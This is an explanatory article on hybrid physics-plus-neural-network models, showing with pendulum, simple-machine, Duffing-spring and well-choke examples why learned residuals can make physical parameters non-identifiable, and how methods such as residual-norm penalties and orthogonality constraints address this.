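# What physics-constrained machine learning shows about building interpretable AI systems

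## Models that join known physics to a learned part

Physics-constrained machine learning builds computer models partly from known scientific laws and partly from data. The result is typically a hybrid model, which combines known equations with a component learned from measurements. Scientists and engineers use hybrid models for systems such as lakes, chemical reactors, turbulent flow, robots and the weather. Equations written from first principles leave things out, either because nobody fully understands the process or because the full calculation would take too long. A model learned from data alone needs a lot of data, and its forecasts can violate laws as basic as the conservation of mass.

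Many researchers also expect a hybrid model to be easier to understand than an ordinary neural network, since part of it consists of equations whose quantities have names and units. Those quantities may or may not keep their meaning when the equations are combined with a flexible network, and this matters for any attempt to build AI systems with readable parts.

### A pendulum without its friction

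A swinging pendulum that slowly comes to rest obeys, to a good approximation, this equation:

d²θ/dt² + ω₀² sin θ + α dθ/dt = 0

Here θ is the angle from the vertical and t is time. The first term is the pendulum's angular acceleration, the second is the pull of gravity back towards the middle, and the third is friction, which grows with speed. The number ω₀, measured in radians per second, sets the period. Without friction, a small swing takes T₀ = 2π/ω₀ seconds. For a weight on a light rod of length L, ω₀² equals g/L, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so one can check ω₀ by measuring the rod.

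If friction is left out, the rest of the equation becomes the physical part of a hybrid model, with ω₀ as its one parameter. *NeuralFMU* (2021), a paper on placing engineering simulations inside neural networks, describes neglecting or greatly simplifying friction as a typical modelling assumption, and choosing friction parameters as difficult and error-prone. The frictionless model predicts a pendulum that swings forever. The misfit is the difference between that prediction and the observed swing, which dies out.

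*Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (Yin, Le Guen and colleagues, 2020) tested this case by fitting the frictionless pendulum equation to 25 simulated recordings of a damped pendulum, each 40 time steps long with a little noise added. The forecasts were poor, as expected. More surprisingly, the estimated period was wrong by 13.2%.

Leaving out friction distorts the estimated period because the equation has only one adjustable number, and the fitting procedure changes that number to reduce the error, whatever its source. Yin and colleagues give the example of a swing that dies away as e⁻ᵗ cos t, fitted with a frictionless curve, cos(√a t), where a stands for ω₀². The best value of a depends on how long the recording lasts, even though the pendulum is the same. A parameter can therefore be misleading even in a model with no neural network.

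The hybrid model adds a learned part, D, to make up the misfit. In simplified form:

d²θ/dt² = −ω₀² sin θ + D(θ, dθ/dt)

D is a neural network that takes in the angle and the speed and returns an extra acceleration. Statisticians call such a term a discrepancy, and engineers usually call it a residual. Ideally, training makes D equal to −α dθ/dt, the missing friction. With a learned part of this kind, Yin and colleagues reduced the error in the period to 4.0%. The logarithm of the forecasts' mean squared error, where lower is better, fell from −0.14 to −7.86, compared with −2.84 for a neural network with no physics. Fitting the full equation, including friction, gave lower errors on both measures, with an average parameter error of 0.45%.

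### How the learned part learns

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers called weights, adds some constants, and passes the results through a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. With enough layers and weights, the network can approximate complicated relationships. The weights have no units and no individual meaning. The pendulum network of Yin and colleagues has three layers of 200 units, so it has tens of thousands of weights alongside a single physical parameter.

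Training begins with more or less random weights and a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the predictions are. For the pendulum, a numerical solver starts from the first recorded angle and speed and steps the hybrid equation forward in time. The loss adds up the gaps between this computed path and the recorded one. The computer then works out, for every weight w, how much the loss L would rise if that weight rose slightly. This slope is the gradient, and the computer moves each weight a small step against it:

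w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. This procedure, called gradient descent, usually brings the loss down to a low value after thousands of repetitions. A network with many weights and little data can memorise the noise in its recordings, so researchers test it on recordings they kept out of training.

The same rule can adjust ω₀. In *Physics-Guided Deep Learning for Dynamical Systems*, Wang and Yu (2021) distinguish joint training, which adjusts the physical parameters and the weights together, from two-stage training, which fits the equations alone and then trains the network on the remaining error. Two-stage training prevents the network from changing the physical parameters but keeps any bias from the first fit, such as the 13.2% above. Joint training can correct that bias, but gradient descent adjusts ω₀ like any other parameter, in whatever way lowers the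 loss.

### Four ways of joining the parts

Chemical engineers adopted this approach early. In 1992 Psichogios and Ungar joined a partial physical model of a bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow, to a neural network in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*. Others followed within a couple of years, and the approach now has several names, including "grey-box" and "semi-parametric" modelling. Rudolph, Kurz and Rakitsch (2024) sorted the many designs into four basic patterns in *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns*. In their notation, x is the input, P the physical part, D the learned part and H the hybrid model.

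The pendulum above is an example of a residual added to the equations:

H(x) = P(x) + D(x)

Researchers can add the residual inside the equation of motion, as Yin and colleagues did, or to the finished forecast. In their survey *Integrating Scientific Knowledge with Machine Learning for Engineering and Environmental Systems*, Willard, Jia and colleagues (2020) call correcting a physical model's errors the oldest and most common approach. It requires little beyond a working physical model. In some cases, the hybrid also falls back on the physics where data run out, as it did when Rudolph and colleagues trained a residual on an oscillator whose sensor had a blackout. They used a statistical method whose corrections return to zero far from the data, which an ordinary neural network's corrections are not guaranteed to do.

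In the second pattern, a network sets the physical parameters:

H(x) = P(x, D(x))

The equations stay intact, and the network supplies a number used in them. *From Hybrid Mechanistic--Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026) gives the example of a bioreactor, where the mass balances are fixed and the network learns how fast the cells grow at a given concentration and temperature. For pendulums whose periods differ from one recording to the next, a network could read the start of a recording and return a value of ω₀ for the equation. Hydrologists use this design to model river flow. The design is attractive because the network affects the forecast only through a named quantity. However, the name comes from the quantity's place in the equation, and the network may put any number there that improves the forecast.

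One can also run the physics first and hand its output to a network:

H(x) = D(x, P(x))

Willard and colleagues describe a model of lake temperature in which a physical simulation produces temperatures, and a network makes the final prediction from these and the weather data that drove the simulation. For the pendulum, the frictionless equation would predict an endless swing, and the network would correct it to one with shrinking arcs. The physical part has the least control over the result in this design, because the network can ignore the output of P.

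The last pattern imposes physical laws on a network, H(x) = D_P(x), and there need be no separate physical model at all. A hard constraint is a law that the construction makes impossible to break. Hamiltonian neural networks are the standard example. The network learns a single function E(q, p), the energy at position q and momentum p, and classical mechanics supplies the motion:

dq/dt = ∂E/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂E/∂q

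The energy then changes at the rate (∂E/∂q)(∂E/∂p) − (∂E/∂p)(∂E/∂q), which is zero whatever the weights are. This guarantees that the model conserves energy, but the guarantee is useful only if the real system conserves energy too. A damped pendulum loses energy, and on the data of Yin and colleagues a Hamiltonian network scored −0.35, far worse than the −2.84 of a network with no built-in physics (lower is better).

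A soft constraint puts the law into the loss function:

Loss = error on the data + λ · (size of the weights) + γ · (violation of the law)

The numbers λ and γ set how much each penalty counts. For lakes, the violation might be a prediction that puts denser water above lighter water. Computing this violation requires no measurements, so the network can learn from it even where nobody has measured the lake's temperature. But Willard and colleagues stress that the penalty does not guarantee physical consistency or good behaviour in new conditions. The penalty is also used only during training, and the trained model has the structure of an ordinary network.

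Designers often mix these patterns. Long, Solak and Ajoudani (2026), in *Dissipative Latent Residual Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, note that an unconstrained residual may add artificial energy to a mechanical system, whereas friction can only remove it. They therefore built a residual that cannot increase the energy, whatever its weights. They tested it on a real helicopter system and compared it with alternatives that included a version with only a soft penalty.

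### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

A hybrid model is arguably interpretable by design, because it is built so that its working parts have a stated meaning. An engineer who opens the pendulum model finds ω₀, knows what it stands for, and can compare it with the length of the rod. The model uses that same number to compute its forecast, so an explanation based on ω₀ describes the actual computation.

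The alternative is to train an opaque network and explain it later. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) call this post-hoc interpretation and contrast it with methods people can read directly, such as linear regression. For a pendulum, a researcher might train a plain network on the recordings and then fit a probe, a small second model that tries to predict the pendulum's energy from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that those numbers contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Cybinski and Dawid write in *Beyond Explainability* that disorder in physical data can also act like deliberately misleading noise and cause explanation methods to fail. They prefer networks with interpretable parts, but say the best designs depend largely on the task.

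A hybrid model still contains a network, so some of its behavior always has to be explained after training. This is easy for the pendulum, because one can plot D against speed and check whether it forms a straight line through zero, as it should for this kind of friction. A network with hundreds of inputs can't be plotted this way.

Researchers disagree about how much the physics improves interpretability. *From Hybrid Mechanistic--Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* treats interpretability as something that hybrids inherit from their equations. Willard and colleagues claim less. Their summary of methods lists interpretability as a possible benefit of building physics into a network's architecture, but lists only improved accuracy for physical and learned models that run together. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*,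 claims only "partial interpretability" and makes even that depend on identifying the scientific parameters correctly. Takeishi's position seems right, because a wrong ω₀ is as easy to read as a correct one, and it does more harm than an unlabeled number because people will believe it.

### Three tests of physical meaning

The most direct way to check whether a parameter represents the quantity it is named after is to compare it with a known value. This is easy in a simulation, where the researcher chooses the value. Takeishi simulated a pendulum with a frequency of 2/3 and reported the error in the recovered frequency separately from the forecast error. Ordinary training gave a frequency error of about 0.020 and a forecast error of 0.091. A method that penalises the size of the network's output cut the frequency error to 0.0004, but its forecast error rose to 0.43, the worst of the six methods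 compared. Forecast accuracy therefore cannot replace this check. With real equipment, the reference value is less certain, and Takeishi warns that often no single correct value exists.

Another check compares a model's untrained variables, which it computes but which nobody fitted to data, with independent measurements. If the training data contain only the pendulum's motion, the friction force implied by D is an untrained variable, and a sensor at the pivot could measure it. In a river model, soil moisture might be one. Researchers do not always make this comparison. *On architectural choices for interpretability and thermodynamic consistency* (2026), a paper on networks that predict stress in materials, mentions earlier work that never compared the network's internal variables with those of the detailed simulation behind it. The same paper cites a result that, under certain assumptions,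 the data determine learned internal variables only up to a linear transformation. Two equally good models can then represent the same variables in different scales and mixtures, and neither set has units until someone compares it with a measurement.

The remaining test is to change a part and check whether the effect matches what physics predicts. Wetzel and colleagues note that some researchers define an interpretable model as one that allows such targeted changes. Cutting a pendulum's rod to a quarter of its length quadruples ω₀² and should halve the period of small swings. Suppose that, after training, the learned part supplies a fifth of the restoring pull that should come from gravity alone. The hybrid still reproduces every recording. But quadrupling ω₀² in the physical part multiplies the total pull by only 3.4, so the predicted period falls by 46% instead of 50%. Timing a real pendulum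 with the shorter rod would reveal the error, even if nobody had known the true ω₀ beforehand.

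## Why the learned part can make physical parameters arbitrary

In the example of the shortened rod, the learned part supplied a fifth of gravity's pull, and this was not visible in the recordings. It could also have supplied half the pull, or all of it, or pushed against gravity while an oversized ω₀ made up the difference. When a hybrid model adds a flexible learned part to its equations, that part can compensate in the same way for any value of the physical parameter.

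### Every value fits equally well

Write the physical part as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ now stands for an unknown physical parameter instead of an angle. The learned part is g(x), the prediction is f(x; θ) + g(x), and y(x) is the true response. Pick any θ at all, and let

g(x) = y(x) − f(x; θ)

The prediction is then f(x; θ) + y(x) − f(x; θ), which equals y(x). It is exact, and θ has cancelled out.

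Suppose the true relationship is y = 2x and the physical part of the model is θx. The correct value of θ is 2, which leaves no residual for the network to learn. But the model predicts perfectly for any θ if the network learns the residual (2 − θ)x. If θ is 0, the network learns the whole relationship, 2x. If θ is 5, it learns −3x, which cancels the excess from the physical part.

Takeishi expresses this with a profile loss. Let L(θ, φ) be the loss for a physical parameter θ and network weights φ. The profile loss is the lowest loss the model can reach at a given θ, once the network has adapted to it:

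J(θ) = min over φ of L(θ, φ)

Without a learned part, and with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean squared error in the example is (2 − θ)²/3. This is 0 at θ = 2 and 3 at θ = 5, so the data clearly identify θ = 2 as the correct value. With a flexible learned part, J(θ) is 0 for every θ. With a real network and noisy data, J(θ) is roughly the same small number for every θ, so the value that minimises it is largely arbitrary.

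Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine its value uniquely. Takeishi assumes that θ would be identifiable if one could observe the physical part's output directly, so the ambiguity comes from the learned part. The argument also assumes that this output is not observed, though extra measurements can sometimes change that, and that the network is flexible enough to approximate any function. The result then applies to more than sums of the physical and learned parts. If the network takes the physical part's output as an input, it can give that input no weight, and J(θ) is flat again.

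When the model is a sum, the learned part can make θ arbitrary without being fully flexible. Moving from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the physical part by f(x; θ₂) − f(x; θ₁), and the learned part only has to be able to cancel that change. In the example, the change is a multiple of x, so a learned part with a single weight, g(x) = wx, is flexible enough. If the designer allowed only residuals with zero slope at x = 0, the residual (2 − θ)x would be impossible unless θ were 2, and θ would be identifiable.

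Training still returns a single value for θ, but in the single-weight case that value depends on where θ started. The loss depends only on the sum θ + w, so it has the same slope with respect to each, and gradient descent changes both by equal amounts. If w starts at 0, θ stops halfway between its initial value and 2. A researcher who starts θ at 0.5 gets 1.25, and one who starts it at 5 gets 3.5. Both models predict perfectly, and their values of θ differ only because the starting guesses did. Training is less predictable in real networks, which is one reason Yin and colleagues also penalised the size of the residual.

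### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians met this problem long before neural networks became common in physics. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) considers simulators that need input values nobody knows. Calibration means learning those values from observations of the real system. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (Tuo and Wu, 2015) gives the example of spot welding, where electrodes press two metal sheets together and pass a current through them. The engineer sets the load and the current, but the simulator also needs the electrical resistance where the sheets touch, which the engineer cannot measure in the experiment.

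Kennedy and O'Hagan's model, in the notation used above, is

y(x) = ρ f(x; θ) + δ(x) + e

Here ρ is a scale factor, e is measurement noise, and δ(x) is the discrepancy between the simulator and reality. Later work often sets ρ to 1, which makes this an additive hybrid model with δ in place of the network.

The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The prior for δ is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel is a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs s and t are correlated, for instance exp(−φ(s − t)²), where φ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Under such a prior, small, smooth residuals are more probable than large or jagged ones. When several values of θ fit the data equally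 well, those that leave small, smooth residuals are therefore more probable, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the real system's residual is also small and smooth.

### The simple machine

In 2014 Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan tried the method on an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work y. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, sets out the example. An ideal machine would deliver y = θx, where θ is its efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction and other losses grow with effort, and the real machine delivers

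y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 4, it delivers about 2.17 units of work instead of 2.6. The efficiency still has a definite physical meaning, because it is the slope of the true curve at zero effort, where the losses vanish.

An analyst who ignores the misfit fits a straight line through the origin. With 11 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4, O'Hagan estimated an efficiency of 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations, the estimate was 0.571 and the standard deviation 0.012. Unlimited data would give 0.565. The true efficiency is about three standard deviations from the first estimate and more than six from the second, so extra data only make the analyst more confident of a wrong value. The estimate also depends on the range of efforts observed. For the same machine, unlimited data would give 0.605 between 0.1 and 2, and 0.529 between 2 and 6. Similarly,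 the best-fitting frequency of the frictionless pendulum changed with the length of the recording.

Adding δ can make the estimate of θ worse, even though the misfit no longer has to go into θ. In an example from *Physical Parameter Calibration*, Li and Xiong (2022) report that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, with no special knowledge about the misfit, gives average estimates of 0.535 from 31 observations and 0.533 from 61. Both are further from the true value of 0.65 than the estimates that ignored the misfit. The method also gives a much wider uncertainty, which is more realistic, and O'Hagan notes that this does not get worse as data accumulate. In this example, though, even the wider distribution missed the true value.

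With an efficiency of 0.533, the residual at effort x would have to be 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x) − 0.533x. This is positive at every effort up to 4, as if friction added work. The prior did nothing to prevent this, because a Gaussian process centred on zero makes gains as probable as losses.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then added what an engineer might know about friction. They required the residual to be zero at zero effort, with zero slope there, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates rose to 0.641 and 0.638, close to the truth. The zero-slope condition probably does much of the work, since the efficiency is by definition the slope of the curve at that point. Li and Xiong object that such precise knowledge is hard to come by. They propose fixing only the average of the misfit that would remain at the correct θ, over some range of efforts. Their results show how closely the estimate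 follows the assumption:

| Assumption about the misfit | Efficiency from 31 observations | Efficiency from 61 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and centred on zero (Kennedy and O'Hagan) | 0.535 | 0.533 |
| Zero with zero slope at the origin, then falling | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Averages zero between efforts of 0.2 and 4 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| Averages zero between efforts of 0.2 and 1 | 0.629 | 0.629 |
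| Has its true average, −0.159, between 0.2 and 4 | 0.650 | 0.650 |

Doubling the data changes the estimates by at most 0.003, while changing the assumption changes them by up to 0.117. The last row matches the true value exactly, but calculating the true average requires already knowing the efficiency.

### Why more data need not help

In most Bayesian analyses the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. Here the data determine only the sum of the physical part and the residual, and the prior alone determines how to divide it. Suppose that measurements have revealed the true response y exactly at some set of inputs, and take ρ as 1. Bayes's rule then gives

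p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) × p_δ(y − f(·; θ))

The first factor is the prior probability of θ, and the second is the prior probability of the residual that θ would require. The analyst chose both distributions before seeing data. Further measurements determine y in finer detail, but they never add a factor that depends on how close θ is to the physical quantity it is named after.

Tuo and Wu analysed a simplified version of the method, with no measurement noise and a simulator that takes little compute to run. They showed that as measurements fill the range of inputs, the estimate converges to the θ whose residual is smallest in a norm defined by the kernel. A different kernel generally gives a different estimate, even with unlimited data.

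The yardstick can also penalise rapid wiggles in a simulator's error far more than the error's size. One of Tuo and Wu's examples involves a choice among three simulators. The first two have large, smooth errors, while the third has an error that is a small, rapid wave. The third is the most accurate at every input. With measurements at eleven evenly spaced points, the method scored the three at about 13, 58 and 17,979, where lower is better, and so chose the first. Estimating the kernel's φ from the data, instead of fixing it in advance, led to the same choice.

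Tuo and Wu's remedy is to define the "true" θ as the value that brings the simulator closest to reality in mean squared error, which makes the parameter unique. This definition is sensible for a tuning parameter with no physical meaning, but it can be badly wrong for a physical parameter. Li and Xiong consider a ball falling through air and a simulator that leaves out air resistance. The true gravitational acceleration in their example is 10 metres per second squared, but the best-fitting value is 7.41.

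Researchers still hold this view. In *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026) write that the parameters and the discrepancy are confounded, so the prior must constrain at least one of them well. They add that the prior for the discrepancy can keep influencing the parameter estimate however much data one collects.

### Sound predictions from a wrong parameter

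According to the same review, Kennedy and O'Hagan's framework is still widely considered a gold standard for prediction within the range of the data. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, show mathematically why it can predict well even when it estimates θ badly.

For a given θ, the method subtracts f(x; θ) from each measurement and interpolates what is left. To predict at a new input, it adds f(x; θ) back. The true response is also f(x; θ) plus a leftover, so the physical part cancels when one compares the two, and the only error is in interpolating the leftover. For noise-free data, Tuo and Wu bound this error as follows:

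error ≤ C × hᵛ × (size and roughness of the leftover)

Here h is the largest distance from any point in the range to the nearest measurement, v depends on the smoothness of the kernel, and C is a constant. As measurements fill the range, h and the prediction error shrink to zero, even for the worst θ that the prior allows. The choice of θ affects only the last factor. A good value leaves a smoother leftover, which takes fewer measurements to learn. Tuo and Wu prove that predictions also converge when the measurements are noisy.

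So a test on held-out data from the same range cannot validate a physical parameter. An engineer who reads 0.533 from the simple machine's model will conclude that the machine wastes 47% of the effort even under a light load, when it wastes 35%. The model may still predict the work done at an effort of 1.5 very accurately.

Tuo and Wu's guarantee applies only within the range of the data. O'Hagan tried predicting the machine's work at an effort of 6 from observations up to 4, and found that more observations did not help, because none of them gave information about the residual at 6. To extrapolate, an engineer needs to know how the losses grow as well as the correct efficiency. The true work at 6 is 3.0 units, but the ideal equation gives 3.9 with the correct efficiency of 0.65 and 3.2 with the wrong efficiency of 0.533.

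### Plausible values in six petroleum wells

In *Identifiability and physical interpretability of hybrid, gray-box models*, Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland (2020) accept that hybrid models are rarely identifiable, but argue that the parameters can stay physically meaningful if priors keep them near sensible values.

Their case is the choke valve that regulates the flow from a petroleum well. A mechanistic model, built from balances of mass and momentum, computes the oil flow from pressures, temperatures and the valve's opening. It has six uncertain physical parameters, including the densities of oil and water, the molar mass of the gas, and a discharge coefficient that corrects for modelling errors. In the hybrid version, a neural network learns how the flow area depends on the valve's opening. The network also absorbs the discharge coefficient, and the rest of the equations stay as they were.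 Training minimises

Σ (prediction errors)² + Σ (σₑ²/σᵢ²)(θᵢ − μᵢ)²

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the expected value and standard deviation of each physical parameter, and σₑ is that of the measurement noise. There is a separate penalty on the network's weights.

Hotvedt and colleagues trained the mechanistic and hybrid models on historical data from six wells in one field, and tested them on each well's latest three months. The median error was 14.0% for the mechanistic model and 9.1% for the hybrid. The hybrid's error ranged from 2.3% to 47.8% across wells. Most of the physical parameters stayed within feasible limits.

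This result is useful to engineers who need forecasts and want to avoid absurd parameters. However, the study's definition of interpretability requires only physically feasible values and outputs that follow physical principles. An efficiency of 0.533 for the simple machine would meet the first requirement.

A second experiment in the same study allows a stricter check, because Hotvedt and colleagues generated the data from the mechanistic model itself and so knew every true value. Without priors, and with no neural network involved, the mechanistic model fitted these data with zero error, yet its estimate of oil density was 979 kg/m³ instead of 760, and its estimate of water density was 1302 instead of 1010. Both densities were about 29% too high, the molar mass of the gas was about a third too high, and the discharge coefficient was 12% too low. In the flow equation, multiplying all the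 densities by k multiplies the flow by √k, and a lower discharge coefficient cancels the change. When the researchers fixed that coefficient at its true value, the other parameters converged to their true values. Hydrologists and statisticians call this equifinality, meaning that different internal settings predict equally well.

With priors, the hybrid's estimate of oil density was 772, much closer to the true value. Its estimate of water density was 1025, exactly the value the researchers had supplied as their expectation, so it was close to the true value of 1010 only because their guess was good.

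The fitted water density was 1025 in every real well and in both models, so the data provided no information about it. An engineer can spot this by comparing each fitted value with its prior. Parameters that moved away from their priors are harder to judge. The prior for the gas's molar mass was 0.027 kg/mol with a standard deviation of 0.003, and in one well the hybrid model's fitted value was 0.045, six standard deviations higher. That well may contain unusually heavy gas, or the parameter may be compensating for an error elsewhere in the equations. The flow data alone cannot show which explanation is right, but a laboratory analysis of the gas could.

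## Training methods that limit the learned part

Laboratory measurements cost money and are impossible for many parameters. Engineers therefore often choose a parameter's value during training, using a rule that picks one value from all those that fit equally well. Hotvedt and colleagues applied their rule to the physical parameters, giving each an expected value and a standard deviation. Most other methods instead restrict the network, so that the equations explain as much of the data as they can and the network explains only the rest.

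### The smallest residual that fits

Yin and colleagues turned this principle into a method called APHYNITY, which produced the hybrid pendulum results described earlier. Write F for the true law of motion, which gives the rate of change of the system's state X. For a pendulum, the state is the angle and the speed. The method splits F into a physical part F_p and a residual F_a, and solves this problem:

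minimise ‖F_a‖ subject to dX/dt = F_p(X) + F_a(X) along every recorded path

The norm ‖F_a‖ measures the size of the residual's output over the recorded states. A real network can't meet the condition exactly, so the algorithm minimises a compromise:

‖F_a‖ + λ × (gap between computed and recorded paths)

Gradient descent adjusts the physical parameters and the network's weights together. After each round, the algorithm raises λ, which sets how much forecast accuracy counts, in proportion to the remaining forecast error. λ grows quickly while the forecasts are poor. Once the error is close to zero, λ hardly changes, and training still penalizes the size of the learned residual.

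Yin and colleagues prove that the ideal problem has exactly one solution under mild conditions. The recorded paths determine F at every state they pass through, so choosing a physical part F_p fixes the residual as F − F_p. The size of the residual is the distance between F and F_p, so minimizing it means finding the physical model nearest to F. There is exactly one nearest model if the set of allowed models is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and that a blend of any two allowed models is also allowed. The frictionless pendulum models meet this condition, since blending two allowed values of ω₀² gives another allowed value. Without convexity, there can be several nearest models, just as the centre of a circle is equally close to every point on the circle.

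Yin and colleagues conclude from this that the method can recover the proper physical parameters. Their conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that the method returns the parameters of the nearest model.

### The nearest model need not be the true one

The Duffing oscillator, a standard example in mechanics, shows the difference. It is a mass on a spring whose stiffness changes as the spring stretches. At displacement v its acceleration is

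−αv + βv³

Here α is the stiffness for small movements (per unit of mass), and β describes how the spring softens as it stretches. Suppose that the engineer knows only the ordinary spring law, so the physical part is −α̃v, where α̃ is the estimate of α. The residual then has to be

(α̃ − α)v + βv³

Its mean square is (α̃ − α)²E[v²] + 2(α̃ − α)βE[v⁴] + β²E[v⁶], where E stands for the average over the recorded displacements. This is smallest when

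α̃ = α − β · E[v⁴]/E[v²]

The estimate equals α only if β is zero. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. If the displacements are spread evenly between −1 and 1, then E[v²] is 1/3 and E[v⁴] is 1/5, and the estimate is 0.7. If they are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.925. The spring is the same in both cases, but the estimate of its supposedly constant stiffness depends on the range of displacements.

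Better training would not help, because the method is designed to minimize the residual. On the wider range, the correct split leaves a residual of 0.5v³. The method instead selects a split that gives identical forecasts but leaves −0.3v + 0.5v³, which is 2.5 times smaller.

Friction on a pendulum is an easier case. Yin and colleagues return to the pendulum whose angle decays as θ = e⁻ᵗ cos t. Its acceleration is −2θ − 2 dθ/dt, so a physical part −aθ should have a = 2. The residual is (a − 2)θ − 2 dθ/dt, and they state that its size is smallest at a = 2. This is true if the angle and angular velocity are uncorrelated across the recorded states, as they nearly are over many full swings with light friction.

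In a single swing that dies away quickly, they are strongly correlated, because the pendulum spends most of the recording returning towards the middle. If the data cover only this swing, from its start until the pendulum rests, the residual is smallest at a = −2/3, as though gravity pushed the pendulum away from the middle. The method would exclude this value because it requires a to be positive. A much weaker correlation of the same kind may explain some of the 4.0% error remaining in the pendulum's period.

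All of Yin and colleagues' tests used simulated data, so the true parameters were known. Besides the pendulum, they simulated a damped wave and a pair of chemicals that react while they diffuse. They also trained the same hybrids with no restraint on the residual. The table gives the average error in the physical parameters:

| Test | Equations alone | With an unrestrained network | With the smallest residual |
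|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, reactions left out | 67.6% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Wave, damping left out | 10.4% | 0.51% | 0.31% |
| Pendulum, friction left out | 13.2% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Chemicals, complete equations | 0.17% | 25.4% | 0.096% |
| Wave, complete equations | 1.38% | 0.71% | 0.70% |
| Pendulum, complete equations | 0.45% | 4.65% | 0.39% |

When the equations were missing something, most of the improvement came from adding a network, and restraining it helped less. The unrestrained network did not make the parameters arbitrary here, probably because networks usually start with small outputs and training stops soon after the fit becomes good. These conditions do not reliably protect the parameters, though. When the equations were complete, an unrestrained network fitted part of the chemistry that the equations already described, and the error rose from 0.17% to 25.4%. Restraining the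 residual prevented this because the correct residual was zero, so the model closest to the equations was the true one.

A large fitted residual is a sign that the physics is incomplete, although a small one does not prove that the parameters are right. When Yin and colleagues put friction back into the pendulum equations, the residual's squared norm fell from 132 to 8.5.

### Comparing the hybrid with its physics alone

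Penalising the size of the network's output is unsuitable when the network receives the output of the physical part and makes the final prediction, H(x) = D(x, P(x)). The network's output is then the whole forecast, so shrinking it would push the forecast towards zero.

In 2021 Takeishi and Alexandros Kalousis proposed comparing the hybrid with a reduced model in which something much simpler replaces the network. As Takeishi describes it, the penalty is the average of

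‖H(x) − H′(x)‖²

where H′ is the reduced model. If the physical part already predicts the right kind of quantity, H′ can simply be P(x). If it produces an angle and the data are images, H′ might be a linear map from one to the other, fitted along with everything else. The network can still change the forecast, but the loss rises as it moves the forecast away from what the physics can deliver.

For a simple sum, H is P + D and H′ is P, so their difference is D and the method is the same as the norm penalty. It would give the same 0.7 for the Duffing spring. Someone also has to design a reduced model for every new architecture, and a badly chosen reduced model could penalise correct physics.

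*HYCO* (Liverani and Zuazua, 2025) goes further and keeps two complete models, a numerical solver for the equations and a separate network. Training alternates between them, using a loss that penalises disagreement. It first adjusts the solver's parameters to match the network's current predictions, then adjusts the network's weights to match both the solver and the data. Liverani and Zuazua report that this recovers parameters from sparse data better than several standard methods. In their introductory example, though, the solver used the same equations that had generated the data, with only two diffusion coefficients unknown, so the example tests how the method handles scarce data but gives little evidence of how it handles missing physics.

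### Forbidding overlap

Another approach requires the residual to be orthogonal to the physical part, meaning that their product averages to zero over the data. Neither part then contains any multiple of the other.

Statisticians developed a version of this for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. Chakraborty, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal calibration via posterior projections with applications to the Schwarzschild model*, set out the condition that Plumlee proposed in 2017:

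average over x of [δ(x) · ∂f(x; θ)/∂θ] = 0

The derivative ∂f/∂θ describes how the simulator's output responds to a small change in θ. The condition therefore keeps the discrepancy δ from containing anything that a small adjustment of θ could have produced. Plumlee enforced the condition by altering the Gaussian process kernel so that every function drawn from the prior satisfies it. Chakraborty and colleagues let the analyst choose any prior and then project the results onto the functions that satisfy the condition.

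Orthogonality removes the ambiguity, but the θ that minimises the mean squared gap between simulator and reality must satisfy the same condition. For the simple machine, ∂f/∂θ is x, and the condition holds at an efficiency of 0.565, while the true efficiency is 0.65. The analyst who ignored the misfit altogether got the same 0.565 with unlimited data. For the Duffing spring, the condition is E[v × residual] = 0, which leads to the formula above and again to 0.7.

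Chakraborty and colleagues are open about this and, like Tuo and Wu, define the best parameter as the one that minimises the gap. They apply the method to a simulator of stellar orbits that astronomers use to estimate the mass of the black hole at a galaxy's centre. That mass is a physical quantity, so the definition has the same drawback as it had for the falling ball.

Orthogonality offers more when researchers do not know which equations apply. They can start from a library of candidate terms, such as θ, θ² and sin θ, and let training choose a few of them. To keep the list short, the loss includes a penalty on the coefficients' absolute values, which drives many to zero but also shrinks the ones that remain. Richter and Kilbertus (2026), in *OrthoReg*, show that a norm penalty then fails even if the library is complete. Suppose that the truth is φ₁ + φ₂, where both terms are in the library,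 have size 1 and are orthogonal to each other. With a weight of 0.1 on the coefficients and 0.5 on the squared norm of the residual, their formula gives

equation: 0.85φ₁ + 0.85φ₂,  network: 0.1φ₁ + 0.1φ₂

Both coefficients should be 1. The penalty has shrunk them, and the network has made up part of the difference. The residual is small, but it consists entirely of terms that belong in the equation.

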